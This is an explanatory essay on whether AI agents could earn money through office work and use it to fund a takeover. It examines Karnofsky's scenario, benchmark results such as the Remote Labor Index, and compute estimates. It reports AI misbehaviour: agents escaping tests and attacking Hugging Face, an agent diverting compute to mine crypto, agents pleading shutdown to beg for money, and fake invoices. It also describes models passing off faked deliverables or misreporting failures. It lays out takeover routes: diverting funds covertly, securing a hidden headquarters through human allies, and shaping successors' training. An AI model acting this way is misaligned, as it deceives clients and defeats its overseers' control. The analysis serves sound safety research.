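# Can an AI earn money through white-collar work, and could the earnings fund a takeover?

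## What the question asks

Some writers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing serious harm, argue that AI systems could fund a takeover by doing ordinary jobs. Large numbers of AIs would write code or keep accounts for paying clients, spend the income on hardware to run more AIs, and continue until they could overpower human institutions. Holden Karnofsky makes one version of this argument in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

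The argument claims both that an AI could do office work at a profit and that the profit could give it control. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt the second, however large the profit, because many companies make money and none of them rules the world.

### Agents, copies and compute

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, a long and expensive process of adjusting them against examples. After that, anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model. By itself, a model only turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a way to run code, so it can carry out a task over many steps. If asked to sort out a company's unpaid invoices, a plain chatbot explains how to do it, while an agent opens the files, matches the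 payments and emails the customers who are late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight", though in practice oversight varies greatly between employers.

A copy is one running instance of a model. Duplicating the model's file costs almost nothing, so the number of copies a company can run depends on how many chips it has. To add a second AI tax adviser, a firm needs more chips but doesn't have to find and recruit another person. The new copy has the same skills and weaknesses as the original, so a mistake about a tax rule may appear in every client's return at once.

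*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a way onto the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows a large number of agents coordinating for days without a human directing them, but it isn't evidence about earnings because nobody was paying them for work.

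Every copy needs compute, meaning the chips and chip time used to train or run a model. Training is mostly an up-front cost, while running is a continuing one. Karnofsky compares the two to what Microsoft spent on developing Windows and what it costs him to run Windows on his computer. The comparison captures the gap between the two costs, but running an agent costs more than it may suggest. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and each token takes up a chip for a moment. Suppliers commonly charge by the token, and an agent on a long task uses a lot of them.

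The number of tokens an agent uses depends on who is running it. *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Steinberger, who built the agent program OpenClaw, said he spent $10 million in a single month, a bill OpenAI could absorb. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes an experiment that gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing and used about $2,800 of model time, or roughly $400 each, more than the $300 each started with.

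*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs of running an AI agent as model time, outside software, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. It observes that a human operator typically pays these costs for today's agents, which stop running if the operator stops paying.

### White-collar work and takeover

White-collar work is paid work that people do mainly by thinking, writing and using a computer, and most of it can be done remotely. It consists mostly of what Bengio and colleagues call cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. Karnofsky's essay assumes an AI that can do anything a remote worker could do, but an AI could earn money with much narrower abilities. An agent that could only translate contracts, but did so cheaply and well, would be doing white-collar work.

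In this definition, "paid" implies a client who gives money in exchange for a result. Someone who trades shares for a bank has a white-collar job, but an agent that trades with its own money or is funded by donations has no client.

A takeover means AIs gaining control that humans, acting together, can no longer reverse. If a company can't switch off its own agents but the police, the cloud providers and a couple of governments could do it jointly, no takeover has happened. A takeover need not be violent or fast. A slow handover of decisions to AI systems, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, would count if people could no longer take the decisions back. Karnofsky's "defeat" is narrower and means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

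Researchers more often use the broader term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and Bengio and colleagues both apply it to AI systems that come to operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". A single runaway agent on a few rented servers could meet that description while controlling nothing but itself, so loss of control can fall far short of takeover. People might also cause a loss of control on purpose by releasing highly autonomous systems, as the *Singapore Consensus* points out, so the AI would not have to escape.

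Wealth, influence and job loss are different from takeover, though people confuse them with it. A very rich company still pays taxes, and a court can freeze its accounts. A lobbyist can sway a parliament, but the next parliament may undo the result. AIs could do most office work, leaving millions of people unemployed, while still running on servers that their owners could turn off. Bengio and colleagues cover these subjects in separate chapters, with labour markets under systemic risks, influence and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Karnofsky calls mass unemployment and propaganda real concerns but distinguishes them from the danger he is writing about. Wealth, influence and job loss might each be a step towards a takeover, but evidence that AIs can get rich does not show that they could take over.

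### Three kinds of earner

News stories about AIs making money often leave out who has the money afterwards.

An owned agent's earnings go to the person, company or state that runs it. If a bookkeeping firm uses one to prepare accounts for small shops, the shops pay the firm, and the agent has no claim on the fee. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, writes that an AI agent today counts, legally and morally, as software operated by the person who deploys it. An owned agent can still seem to have no owner. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports on agents, made by a company, that emailed strangers to ask for $20 and warned that they faced shutdown without it.

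A diverting agent works for an owner and secretly keeps part of the money or compute for its own ends. The bookkeeping agent would be one if it did the shops' accounts properly but also sent a little of the firm's income to an account the firm didn't know about. Something close to this has happened with compute. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper about an agent called ROME, reports that during training, without being asked, the agent used some of its developers' chips to mine cryptocurrency, a digital currency that computers can earn by performing calculations. The developers found out through security alerts and at first treated it as a conventional security incident.

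But ROME is an imperfect example. The paper describes the mining as a side effect of training, so the case shows an agent diverting compute but doesn't show that it had any use for the proceeds. The mining also ran on the developers' own hardware, where they could stop it, although the Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggests that the agent had escaped.

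An independent agent is one that no human controls and that spends its earnings itself. An example would be an agent that sells translations online, takes payment in cryptocurrency and rents its own servers, years after the programmer who launched it lost interest. Qu and colleagues call this a self-sovereign agent. It works without human supervision, obtains and spends enough resources to keep itself going, can move or copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. In April 2026 they wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, though they regard one as a near-term possibility.

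Money alone does not make an agent independent. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists as a misconception that an agent becomes autonomous once it has a cryptocurrency wallet, the software that holds and pays out such money. An agent with a wallet can make payments without anyone's approval, but its operator can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on. Being independent is also different from having an unknown maker. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) distinguishes AI that can be traced to a creator from AI that cannot. This distinction helps in deciding who might own an agent but is a poor guide to who controls it, because the police could know who released an agent and find that this person cannot recall it.

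In practice the line between owned and independent agents may blur. Qu and colleagues sketch three ways to divide the income of an agent that makes copies of itself:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. The developer gets nothing and controls nothing.
- All the copies share one wallet with the developer, who profits from their work and can hold them back by withdrawing the funds.
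- Each copy keeps enough to run on and passes part of the surplus to the developer, as a sort of tax.

The tax arrangement is the hardest to classify, because a human profits from agents that would keep operating without that human. Qu and colleagues expect that the arrangements paying the developer will appear early, because developers gain from them.

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI has earned a million dollars. If the agent is owned, the money belongs to its owner, who pays for the compute and decides whether to spend any of the rest on more copies. A diverting agent has hidden the money from its owner and can use it until the owner finds it. Only an independent agent could immediately spend the whole sum on servers without deceiving an owner or asking one for permission.

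In October 2024 a chatbot named Truth Terminal, which posted on the social network X, became known in newspapers as the first AI millionaire. According to Lazar, a stranger had created a cryptocurrency inspired by the bot's jokes, and another user asked for the bot's wallet address so they could send it some. The bot ended up with about 1.93 million units, which were worth more than a million dollars when the price reached 52 cents. It was an owned agent that could act only through its creator, Andy Ayrey, who filtered its posts and chose which messages it would answer. Its wealth was a gift of cryptocurrency whose price swung wildly from day to day, and no client had bought any work from it.

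### The five premises

Written out in order, the argument that AIs could fund a takeover by working has five premises:

1. AIs can do work that clients pay for.
2. The work earns more than it costs.
3. The AIs can receive and keep the money.
4. The sum can grow large.
5. Money can be turned into control.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Agents that do excellent work at a loss depend on a sponsor. Agents that hand all their profit to an owner have nothing to reinvest, and agents that keep a small profit can rent only a few servers. Even agents with an enormous fortune are subject to courts and armies unless the money can buy a way around them. The argument is also weaker than its premises look individually, since a reader who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of about 33%.

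All five claims are about what AIs could do, not why they would do it. Karnofsky also sets aside whether AIs would want to attack anyone and first asks whether they would win. An agent that a company or state owns doesn't fit the list neatly, because its money never becomes the AI's. Any control the money bought would belong, at least at first, to that owner, which is a different kind of danger.

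The question covers money earned through work and excludes theft and fraud. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, for example, an agent running the model Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431, for work it had never done. (The lab voided them at once.) Other agents might break into accounts and take the money directly. ROME's mining is also excluded, because the agent sold no service and used chips that its developers were paying for. Theft and fraud bypass the first two premises, since a thief needs neither a skill that a client would pay for nor a margin over an honest competitor. They also lead victims to complain and the police to investigate. Satisfied clients pay and come back with more work, so honest income, if agents could earn it, might grow for a long time before anyone saw a reason to interfere. The exclusion limits what a negative answer would prove, because AIs with stolen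 money, or with no money at all, might still be dangerous even if one of the premises about work turned out to be false.

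## The argument from many copies to money to force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made money part of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its sixth chapter lists "cognitive superpowers", abilities that could let an AI far cleverer than any human take control of the world, and economic productivity is one of them. As Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay summarizes the list, the AI can get rich quickly, design better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, plan well enough that nobody detects it in time, and develop cheap weapons that overpower armies.

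An AI with all six superpowers would hardly need a job. It might want money for parts and premises, but it could get that by hacking, so it would matter little whether translation or bookkeeping paid well. Earnings matter much more in Karnofsky's own 2022 argument, because he assumes AIs without the superpowers, about as capable as people, and asks whether they could win by outnumbering humans and having more resources.

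### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky takes his numbers from "biological anchors", a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI would need. He supposes that in about 2036 a developer finishes training a single AI that can do any remote worker's job. Training it takes 10³⁰ operations, where an operation is one simple sum on a chip and 10³⁰ is a one followed by thirty zeros. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations every second. If the developer then uses as much compute for running the AI as it used for training it, the running time it gets is:

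10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is a little over 300 million years, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Counting hours would make the number bigger, because a copy that runs day and night works 168 hours a week and an employee works 40. At that rate, 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time staff.

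The estimated number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that figure to hers reduces the number to 30 million. His training run is about ten times larger than the compute her report expected to be available in 2036. He says that using her central assumptions throughout would give even more copies, at a later date. He also admits that assuming a single AI from a single enormous training run is a simplification.

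A reader of the essay asked what would happen if the developer spent its whole budget on training and couldn't afford to run anything. Karnofsky replied that a developer who had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once it had worked. If not, he said, compute was getting cheaper, and someone else would soon be able to afford twice the cost of training. His reply seems right for a company with a product to sell.

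The calculation gives only the number of copies. It assumes an AI that can do any remote job, and therefore assumes premise 1, that AIs can do work clients pay for.

### How many AI workers could real chips run?

Nobody has trained a model with close to 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one human-level copy, the same amount would run about 160,000 copies for a year. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace it would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, several years before his date.

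Developers have far more chips for running models than this suggests, because they also serve customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) for running models, and that they produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. How many workers that equals depends on the number of tokens in a day's work, which is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which would reduce the total to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence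 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The 7 million are equivalent to human workers only on tasks that AI could already do. Most jobs include something the model would have failed at, so OpenAI could not have used it to replace 7 million employees.

Karnofsky's method gives a lower number for the same chips. These could carry out about 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for a little over a million copies at 10¹⁴ operations per second each. Epoch AI used 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common guess for the human brain, and got only about 100,000 copies. Two reasonable ways of counting the workers on one company's chips therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about 70, which is reason to be somewhat suspicious of any single figure.

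Another reader of Karnofsky's essay checked his result using a different method. Having a model write as much text as it was trained on costs roughly as much as the training did, within a factor of ten. If the training text is 20 trillion tokens long, the developer can get about 20 trillion tokens of work for the cost of training. At 240,000 tokens a day, that is about 330,000 working years, which is comparable to a large company's workforce but far fewer than 300 million people. The reader, who began as a sceptic but was largely persuaded by the argument, expected developers to run short of new text before they ran short of chips. In that case, each dollar of training would yield more capable copies but not many more of them.

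Estimates for the future are mostly larger. *Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted enough compute to run 3 million parallel copies of GPT-5, which was a reasonable guess, and ten times as many of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought there might be 100 million human equivalents when AI able to match people generally arrives. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, gives a much more cautious estimate of 6.8 million worldwide in early 2026, partly because it assumes each worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, about twelve times what a person gets through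 at thinking speed.

Li and Bye (2026) give the most useful recent estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from the supply of the special memory that AI chips need, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many chips the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 would allow, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Agents using the most capable models would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once.

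The figure of 140 to 700 million is based on hours worked, so it is higher than the number of agents because they run nonstop. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number of top-model agents running at any moment at 33 to 171 million. This is the number comparable to Karnofsky's 300 million copies, and it is between a ninth and a little over half of his total, nine years before his date. Some of the chips may not start running until after 2027 because data centres take time to build.

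So Karnofsky's population looks plausible, but the agents would run on several companies' models and work for thousands of employers, rather than all belonging to one developer that had just finished a training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. The agents would also have the abilities of current models, which fall short of his all-round remote worker.

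### From copies to a headquarters

In Karnofsky's next step, the copies earn money and spend it on buying or renting more hardware, which runs more copies. He thinks this could quickly take the population into the billions. The step depends on premise 2, that the work earns more than it costs, and premise 4, that the sum can grow large. He offers little support for it. He says that each copy might be as skilled as an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a trader who uses mathematical models, and that together they might build a "virtual economy" that matched or outgrew the human one. He gives no price for their work and no profit margin, and a huge supply of identical workers would tend to push the price down.

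Li and Bye estimate that companies, rather than independent AIs, would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at today's prices. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up with the supply of agents, and agents without clients earn nothing.

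Some of the income in the essay comes from trading on financial markets, which Karnofsky mentions repeatedly. A trading AI would have no clients and would risk its own or its owner's money. Its income wouldn't depend on premise 1, but it would need starting capital and would compete with firms that already trade with powerful computers. Karnofsky doesn't discuss whether a million copies of the same trader could all profit from the same market.

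The copies can also increase their numbers through research. If they find ways to run an AI on less compute, the same chips can run more copies, which can do more research. This is another route to the growth in premise 4, and for a while it needs no income. But Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, which Epoch AI summarises, that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well anyone can split up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

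All these copies run on servers that people can switch off. Karnofsky thinks this makes things harder for the AIs but doesn't stop them. They need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories. The AIs could use money, promises or threats to get a human ally to buy or rent the property. Because it would officially be the ally's, the authorities might not notice anything odd. An AI could also rent servers by posing as an ordinary customer, since customers generally don't have to appear in person.

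This step depends on premise 3, that AIs can receive and keep money. Karnofsky covers the practical side mostly in footnotes. He writes that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency, but he doesn't say how it would open the account.

Once they have a headquarters, the AIs earn more, buy more property and computing power, and build factories. They might make large amounts of military equipment, develop biological weapons, or break into computers so widely that they could disable everyone else's equipment. Karnofsky compares the headquarters to a small country that others hesitate to attack because it could do them serious harm. The headquarters might be underground, or there might be several. This step relies on premise 5, that money can be turned into control, though his version also depends in good part on hacking and weapons research.

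### Two ways it could start

In the scenario Karnofsky thinks more likely, humans create the huge population of AIs themselves because it is profitable. The first developer runs hundreds of millions of copies, and AIs spread through the economy until they help make companies' decisions and perhaps operate vehicles and military drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. He compares them to people before a revolution, who don't attack the government alone because they would fail.

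The AIs in this scenario start as owned agents, and the profits go to companies. Premises 1 and 2 have to hold, or nobody would keep so many AIs running. The AIs themselves need only enough money or server space for a headquarters. Karnofsky suggests that they might exploit security holes in a company's systems to use its servers for their own plans, or to send money to outside accounts, while appearing to work for the company. They would then be diverting agents. Their difficulty would be staying hidden, and a modest amount of diverted money might be enough.

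In the other scenario, people allow human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computing hardware, out of caution. Karnofsky thinks this may be more dangerous, though it sounds safer. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", where the tinder is all the hardware that could run human-level AI but doesn't. A single AI that got loose could hack into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money, then rent more and more of that hardware with little competition from other AIs. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

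Here the AI starts as an independent agent, and the argument depends on all five premises, except for whatever the AI gets by theft or trading. The AI gets its first servers from the break-in, but it needs either money or more hacking to grow from a few copies to millions.

The world at the end of 2026 looks much more like the first scenario. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. An AI that escaped now would have to bid for chip time against companies whose agents are already earning money. The glut that Li and Bye describe would change that, because owners of idle chips would welcome any paying customer.

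### Hostile aims and coordination

Karnofsky explicitly assumes that humans, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. His essay gives no evidence that AIs would be hostile or that AIs made by different companies would join forces. Most of the good objections from readers were about these two assumptions.

One reader expected companies to use AIs to monitor their other AIs effectively. Karnofsky answered that this relied on powerful methods for making AIs behave as intended, that experts disagreed about whether such methods would exist, and that the question was outside the scope of his essay. The reader replied that the real difficulty was trust, because AIs with different owners would have to trust one another before they could conspire, and any way of establishing that trust would probably also help the people overseeing them. Karnofsky had suggested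 that the AIs might open email accounts and write to each other, and the reader asked what would stop a human from posing as an AI and asking about the plans.

None of Karnofsky's replies fully answers this objection. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026 shows that large-scale secret coordination is possible, but those agents all came from one company, so trust was less of a problem for them than it would be in a conspiracy across several companies.

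Other readers asked why AIs built for different purposes would share a goal. Karnofsky agreed that their goals might well conflict, but thought they could still form a coalition against humans if each expected to gain from it, as people with different aims sometimes do. He said he would feel "extremely nervous" if the main argument against a catastrophe were that AIs which each wanted to defeat humanity would fail to cooperate. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely such a coalition is.

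Karnofsky also considers whether people would see the danger coming and stop it. He expects some warning signs but notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very fast. A reader replied that humans could start fighting just as suddenly, and that nearly all of them would be on the same side, unlike in a civil war. The reader conceded that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is patchy.

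Karnofsky returned to the subject in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he had joined the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and the president, so he has a large financial stake in the industry whose risks he was discussing. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how likely it was that a superhuman AI could overpower humanity if it wanted to. Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles would involve AIs coordinating with each other, for instance across companies. He thought people would be in a great deal of trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

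His view of the balance of power had also become more hopeful, or at least more detailed. In 2022 he wrote that having many companies and governments with AI wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to unite against humans. In 2025 he described how things could go well even if only some companies take precautions, because their AIs could detect and counter the rogue ones. The two positions are compatible, since the second supposes that many AIs stay on the human side. But the argument depends heavily on AIs coordinating against humans, which he had simply assumed.

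Karnofsky also considered what an AI should do while it was only about as capable as a person. His starting point was that it should do nothing wrong, be helpful and honest, and wait while people trusted it with more and more of their code and decisions. He now thought a biological weapon, one of the options in the 2022 essay, was one of the worst choices, because it would alarm everyone without giving the AI control. Wiblin objected that a newer model with different goals might replace a patient AI. Karnofsky agreed, and said that such an AI might therefore interfere with its successors' training to make them more like itself.

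In this plan, people give the AI power because its work is useful to them. Premises 1 and 2 therefore still matter, but the AI never has to receive, keep or accumulate money.

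## Whether AI agents can do work that clients pay for

No agent in 2026 matched Karnofsky's all-round remote worker, so premise 1 depends on the narrower range of work that agents can do now. The most direct evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a collection of real freelance projects that researchers give to AI agents to test whether a client would accept the results.

### 240 freelance projects

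The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short projects, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After removing unsuitable samples and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, music production and data analysis. The people who had done the work valued the projects at $143,991 in total. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633. A few very large projects raise those averages, and half of the projects cost $200 or less.

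An agent receives the client's brief and any files it needs, such as a photograph or a voice recording, and must deliver finished work without asking questions. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent may leave out something minor if the professional did too. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues note, however, that early AI work often had glaring errors, and they expect more disagreement as it improves.

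When the RLI launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Those six were worth $1,720, a little over 1% of the value of all the projects, so they were cheaper than average.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The difference seems to come from missing projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. They probably judged the rest later, since 16.1% is 35 successes out of 218 and 15.8% is 38 out of 240. Scale Labs' official leaderboard,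 *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also showed 15.8% in late July and listed no newer model. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after that.

The best score rose more than sixfold in about nine months, but the agents' working conditions also improved. In the first tests, models had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. In a review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first models when it scored about 4%. Those two changes therefore can't explain much of the later rise, which must come mostly from better models and perhaps the inspecting agent.

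### Why evaluators refused the work

In one project, a client wanted to see an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, a long stone with pointed ends. The agent was given a photograph of the ring and a table of specifications, and had to produce a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models. Only closer examination revealed that the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded design that no professional jeweller would deliver.

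GPT-5.5 failed in a more worrying way on a project to redesign a bathroom. The client wanted pictures made from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture and submitted it as if it showed the model. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid before opening the 3D model and discovering the problem.

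Many of the failures at launch were more basic. Mazeika and colleagues looked at about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the AI's deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. In 15%, the parts didn't match, as when a house looked different from one view to the next. A deliverable could have several of these faults. In one type of failure, a video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check their own work, especially when they had to look at it, listen to it or play it.

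The Center for AI Safety found the same weakness when it tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for older models' work matched the human rate of about 3%, then tested it on work by newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them. But an agent that relied on a similar check of its own work would deliver many projects that clients would refuse.

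Newer models may have less trouble with this, because part of the difficulty is operating professional software with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents succeeded about as often on RLI projects that took humans longer, if anything slightly more often. Across such varied work, longer tasks aren't generally harder for agents, though researchers often assume they are when they describe a coding agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The agents can't transcribe a piece of music or try out a video game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but they can finish some drawing and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. This helps anyone hoping to sell an agent's work, because longer projects generally pay more.

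### Higher scores on other tests

AI does much better on GDPval, a test from OpenAI. Experts devised its 1,320 tasks to represent 44 occupations. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment as an account manager, and another is to answer an email about a savings plan as a government employee. Other experts then choose between the AI's work and a human's, or call it a tie. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, the leading results at launch were 47.6% for Claude Opus and 38.8% for GPT-5. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

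Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent might have to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30%, but scored only about 4% on the RLI.

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Files provided | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
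| RLI | 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | Only what the project needs | People, comparing it with the professional's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks devised by experts, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | Experts, comparing it with a human's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks devised by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones | An AI, using a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |

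OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running finished models).

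### Why the numbers differ so much

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Evaluators must be able to view or listen to the results of RLI projects in a web browser, which favours animation and design over work such as phone software. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related fields because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. That suits a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the estimate of what agents could sell. The RLI also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with people, where agents might do badly, so its average could be too high or too low.

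GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suits current models. Mercor's experts revised their tasks with the help of AI to make them harder. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) went further in *GDPx* and chose only fields where they expect the most capable AI to be especially valuable, such as chip design, trading and cybersecurity. The best model scored just 12%. They think it was a mistake to choose GDPval's occupations from the industries that contribute most to the economy, because they expect AI's early revenue to come from a few fields. Their point is a good one for premise 1, since an agent can find clients without having abilities that match the economy as a whole.

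OpenAI's 46% has a different bias, because it covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions this in its summary, but the mention is easy to miss. Researchers presumably keep some of the work they expect an agent to get wrong, so agents may be able to complete a smaller share of all research tasks. A freelance agent could similarly turn down unsuitable jobs.

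Tasks also differ in how much the agent has to work out for itself. On the RLI and GDPval, it gets the necessary information and little else. On APEX-Agents, it must find what it needs among duplicate files, abandoned drafts and papers about other clients. Brand and Burnham think this is closer to office work. They consider the RLI's tidy instructions more realistic for freelancing, where a newcomer normally has little background to learn.

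The benchmarks also use different methods to judge work. An RLI evaluator can reject a project for one critical flaw. A GDPval expert picks the better of two pieces of work, and human experts agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, according to Justified Posteriors. The AI judge in APEX-Agents checks an answer against a list of facts, which seems reasonable for legal analysis but would be a poor way to assess a ring. On GDPval, AI lost mainly because it formatted its work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, rather than because it got facts wrong, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*.

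### From single tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents is that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result, whereas employees have to find out what their boss wants, remember company policy, ask questions and respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham expect that even if agents scored very highly, people would delegate more to them and spend more of their own time planning and checking, as many programmers now do.

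In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but the staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

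Hong (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's tasks in November, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). OpenAI advertises GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version of Astra, as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

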